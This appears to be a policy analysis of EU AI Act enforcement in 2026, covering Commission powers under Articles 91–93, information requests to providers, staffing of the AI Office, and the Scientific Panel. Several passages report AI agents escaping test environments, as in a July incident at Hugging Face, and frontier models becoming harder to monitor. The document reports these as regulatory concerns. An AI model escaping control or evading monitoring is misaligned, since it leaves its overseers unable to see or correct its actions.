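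Under Article 93, the Commission can order safeguards against a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level", so this power depends on how systemic risk is defined. If the AI Office found that a model discriminated against job applicants, the provider could reply that the bias was no worse than in older models and so was not a systemic risk under Article 3(65). Whether the provider had signed the Code would not affect that dispute. The Commission's power to order a recall is not expressly limited to systemic risks, but the Commission would find it hard to defend a recall as necessary without pointing to such a risk.

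Article 93 also allows a settlement. If a provider in talks with the AI Office offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Many cases may end this way, because the Commission gets an enforceable promise without a lawsuit over the meaning of "specific" or "significant".

### Access to Claude Mythos

The Commission's dealings with Anthropic in May 2026 show why it wanted the power in Article 92. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a cyber version of GPT-5.5. The Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Claude Mythos but had not yet discussed access. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say whether it had asked for access. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the model, so the British government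 knew more about it than the Commission did.

Anthropic also offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, before August, according to Pisonero Hernández of the news agency Agence Europe. Virkkunen said at the time that access to models would become mandatory where necessary from August.

Access to a model is now mandatory only within the limits of Article 92. The Commission must give reasons for its request, and the Act must apply to the model, which is debatable if the developer has not released it. Testing also requires staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports 36 staff in the AI Office's evaluation unit, and Pisonero Hernández reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on safety. The drafters of the Safety and Security Chapter had called for 100. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommends at least 160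 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If the AI Office cannot run a demanding cyber or biology test itself, it will have to hire outside experts, and the best of them may already work for the companies that develop the models.

### The requests of August 2026

The Commission first requested information under Article 91 in the last week of August. Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August. The analysis on Mondaq gives 29 August, but at least some were sent earlier, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August.

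One set of questions concerned copyright and training data. It went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on their duties under Article 55. Virkkunen told Euractiv what the Commission wanted to know from the leading developers:

- how they protect their models and buildings, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
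- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

As Virkkunen described them, the four questions leave out the hardest parts of the Code, which are how a company decides which risks are systemic and how much risk it accepts. This may be deliberate, since a provider outside the Code can answer all four without conceding anything about the fixed list, and the AI Office can directly compare the answers of Signatories and other providers.

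The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which leaves some doubt about how binding they were. Euractiv reports that companies are legally obliged to answer, but that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for not answering. Article 91 does not distinguish between simple and stricter requests, but Mondaq describes such a distinction for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises. In those cases, a company need not answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading reply.

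The Commission has not published the list of recipients. They are in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak, and include Chinese companies, according to Arab48. Virkkunen said some providers did not receive a request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. In October, she named OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had signed the Code, as recipients, according to cash.ch. Meta did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether it had received a request. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission publicly named Meta in a request on 2 December, but that request concerned "nudification" apps and came under the Digital Services Act.

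The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the August requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation, and a request does not imply wrongdoing.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The July attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents led to more pointed questions in the autumn. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. On 6 November, the AI Office asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and safety and security practices. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also wanted information about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

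Virkkunen explained the new questions in an interview that ECO published three days later. She said the companies had sent incident reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture, partly because the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. A provider can report an incident "without undue delay" only if it notices the incident, so how well the reporting duty works depends on the provider's monitoring.

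In the summer, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, had complained more harshly that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Commission officials say OpenAI told them before the news became public. Virkkunen's admission about the press lends some support to Benifei's wider point that the AI Office should use its powers more actively.

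The Commission does not seem to have opened formal investigations of the two companies by early November, despite headlines suggesting that it had. Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission always starts by requesting information and that investigations are "also possible".

A Commission official also addressed the dispute over whether the Act covers a model still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes the official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This position is narrower than the Commission's guidelines, which cover a model's whole life from pre-training, and wider than the view of the lawyers who think the Act never covers an unreleased model.

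If the duties start when a model escapes, as the official holds, the provider has no duty to assess the risk of escape beforehand, when an assessment would help most. The Commission could demand an incident report and corrective measures afterwards, but it would have a weak case for penalising poor preparation unless it relied on its own broader guidelines.

Uuk's newsletter for the Future of Life Institute summarises an open letter that urges the EU to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The letter came from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, and two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell also backed it. It also argues that the EU needs the means to check providers' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare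 about themselves.

Virkkunen has said that if a company says its system is very dangerous, it should not put the system on the market, cash.ch reported. The Code is more permissive, because Measure 4.1 would allow a provider to release a highly capable model such as GPT-6 Astra if it could justify its conclusion that its safeguards made the risk acceptable.

### The Scientific Panel and the study of Commitment 8

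The European Commission has appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts under Article 68 of the Act, for renewable terms of 24 months. The panel alerts the AI Office to systemic risks and advises it on classifying and testing models. An alert can prompt the Commission to evaluate a model under Article 92. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair.

The members include Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the Safety and Security Chapter, and Hjalmar Wijk, who investigated the July attack for METR. Their knowledge is useful, but a provider outside the Code might object if someone who helped write the Code advised on whether the provider's alternative was adequate. The experts serve in a personal capacity and publish declarations of interest, and the Commission makes the decision.

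The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, the difficulty of monitoring them, and AI systems that improve themselves. It then contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. At its next meeting, on 23 November, it discussed its first areas of work. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists these as evaluations, cyber risk, CBRN risks, loss of control, and "harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks". Four of the five areas follow the Code's fixed list. "Socio-technical risks" could include discrimination, but the Commission has not said whether it does.

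Guidance on the Code has also begun to appear. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published on 28 October, covers Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Measure 8.1 divides this responsibility into four parts: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The study interprets the Measure by its wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a detailed checklist for companies.

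The invented company B would not accept more than a 0.5% yearly chance of a very costly cyberattack. Its head of product might be responsible for managing that risk and also want to release the model. A risk officer would support and monitor that work, internal auditors would check whether the process was adequate, and a board committee would oversee all of them. If one executive held all four roles, nobody else would have the authority to challenge a 0.4% estimate that put the model under the limit.

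The study does not bind the AI Office or the courts, and a provider outside the Code has no duty to divide responsibility in this way. It could still use the checklist to show that its own arrangements are adequate. The checklist would not help that provider or a Signatory decide whether 0.5% was the right ceiling.
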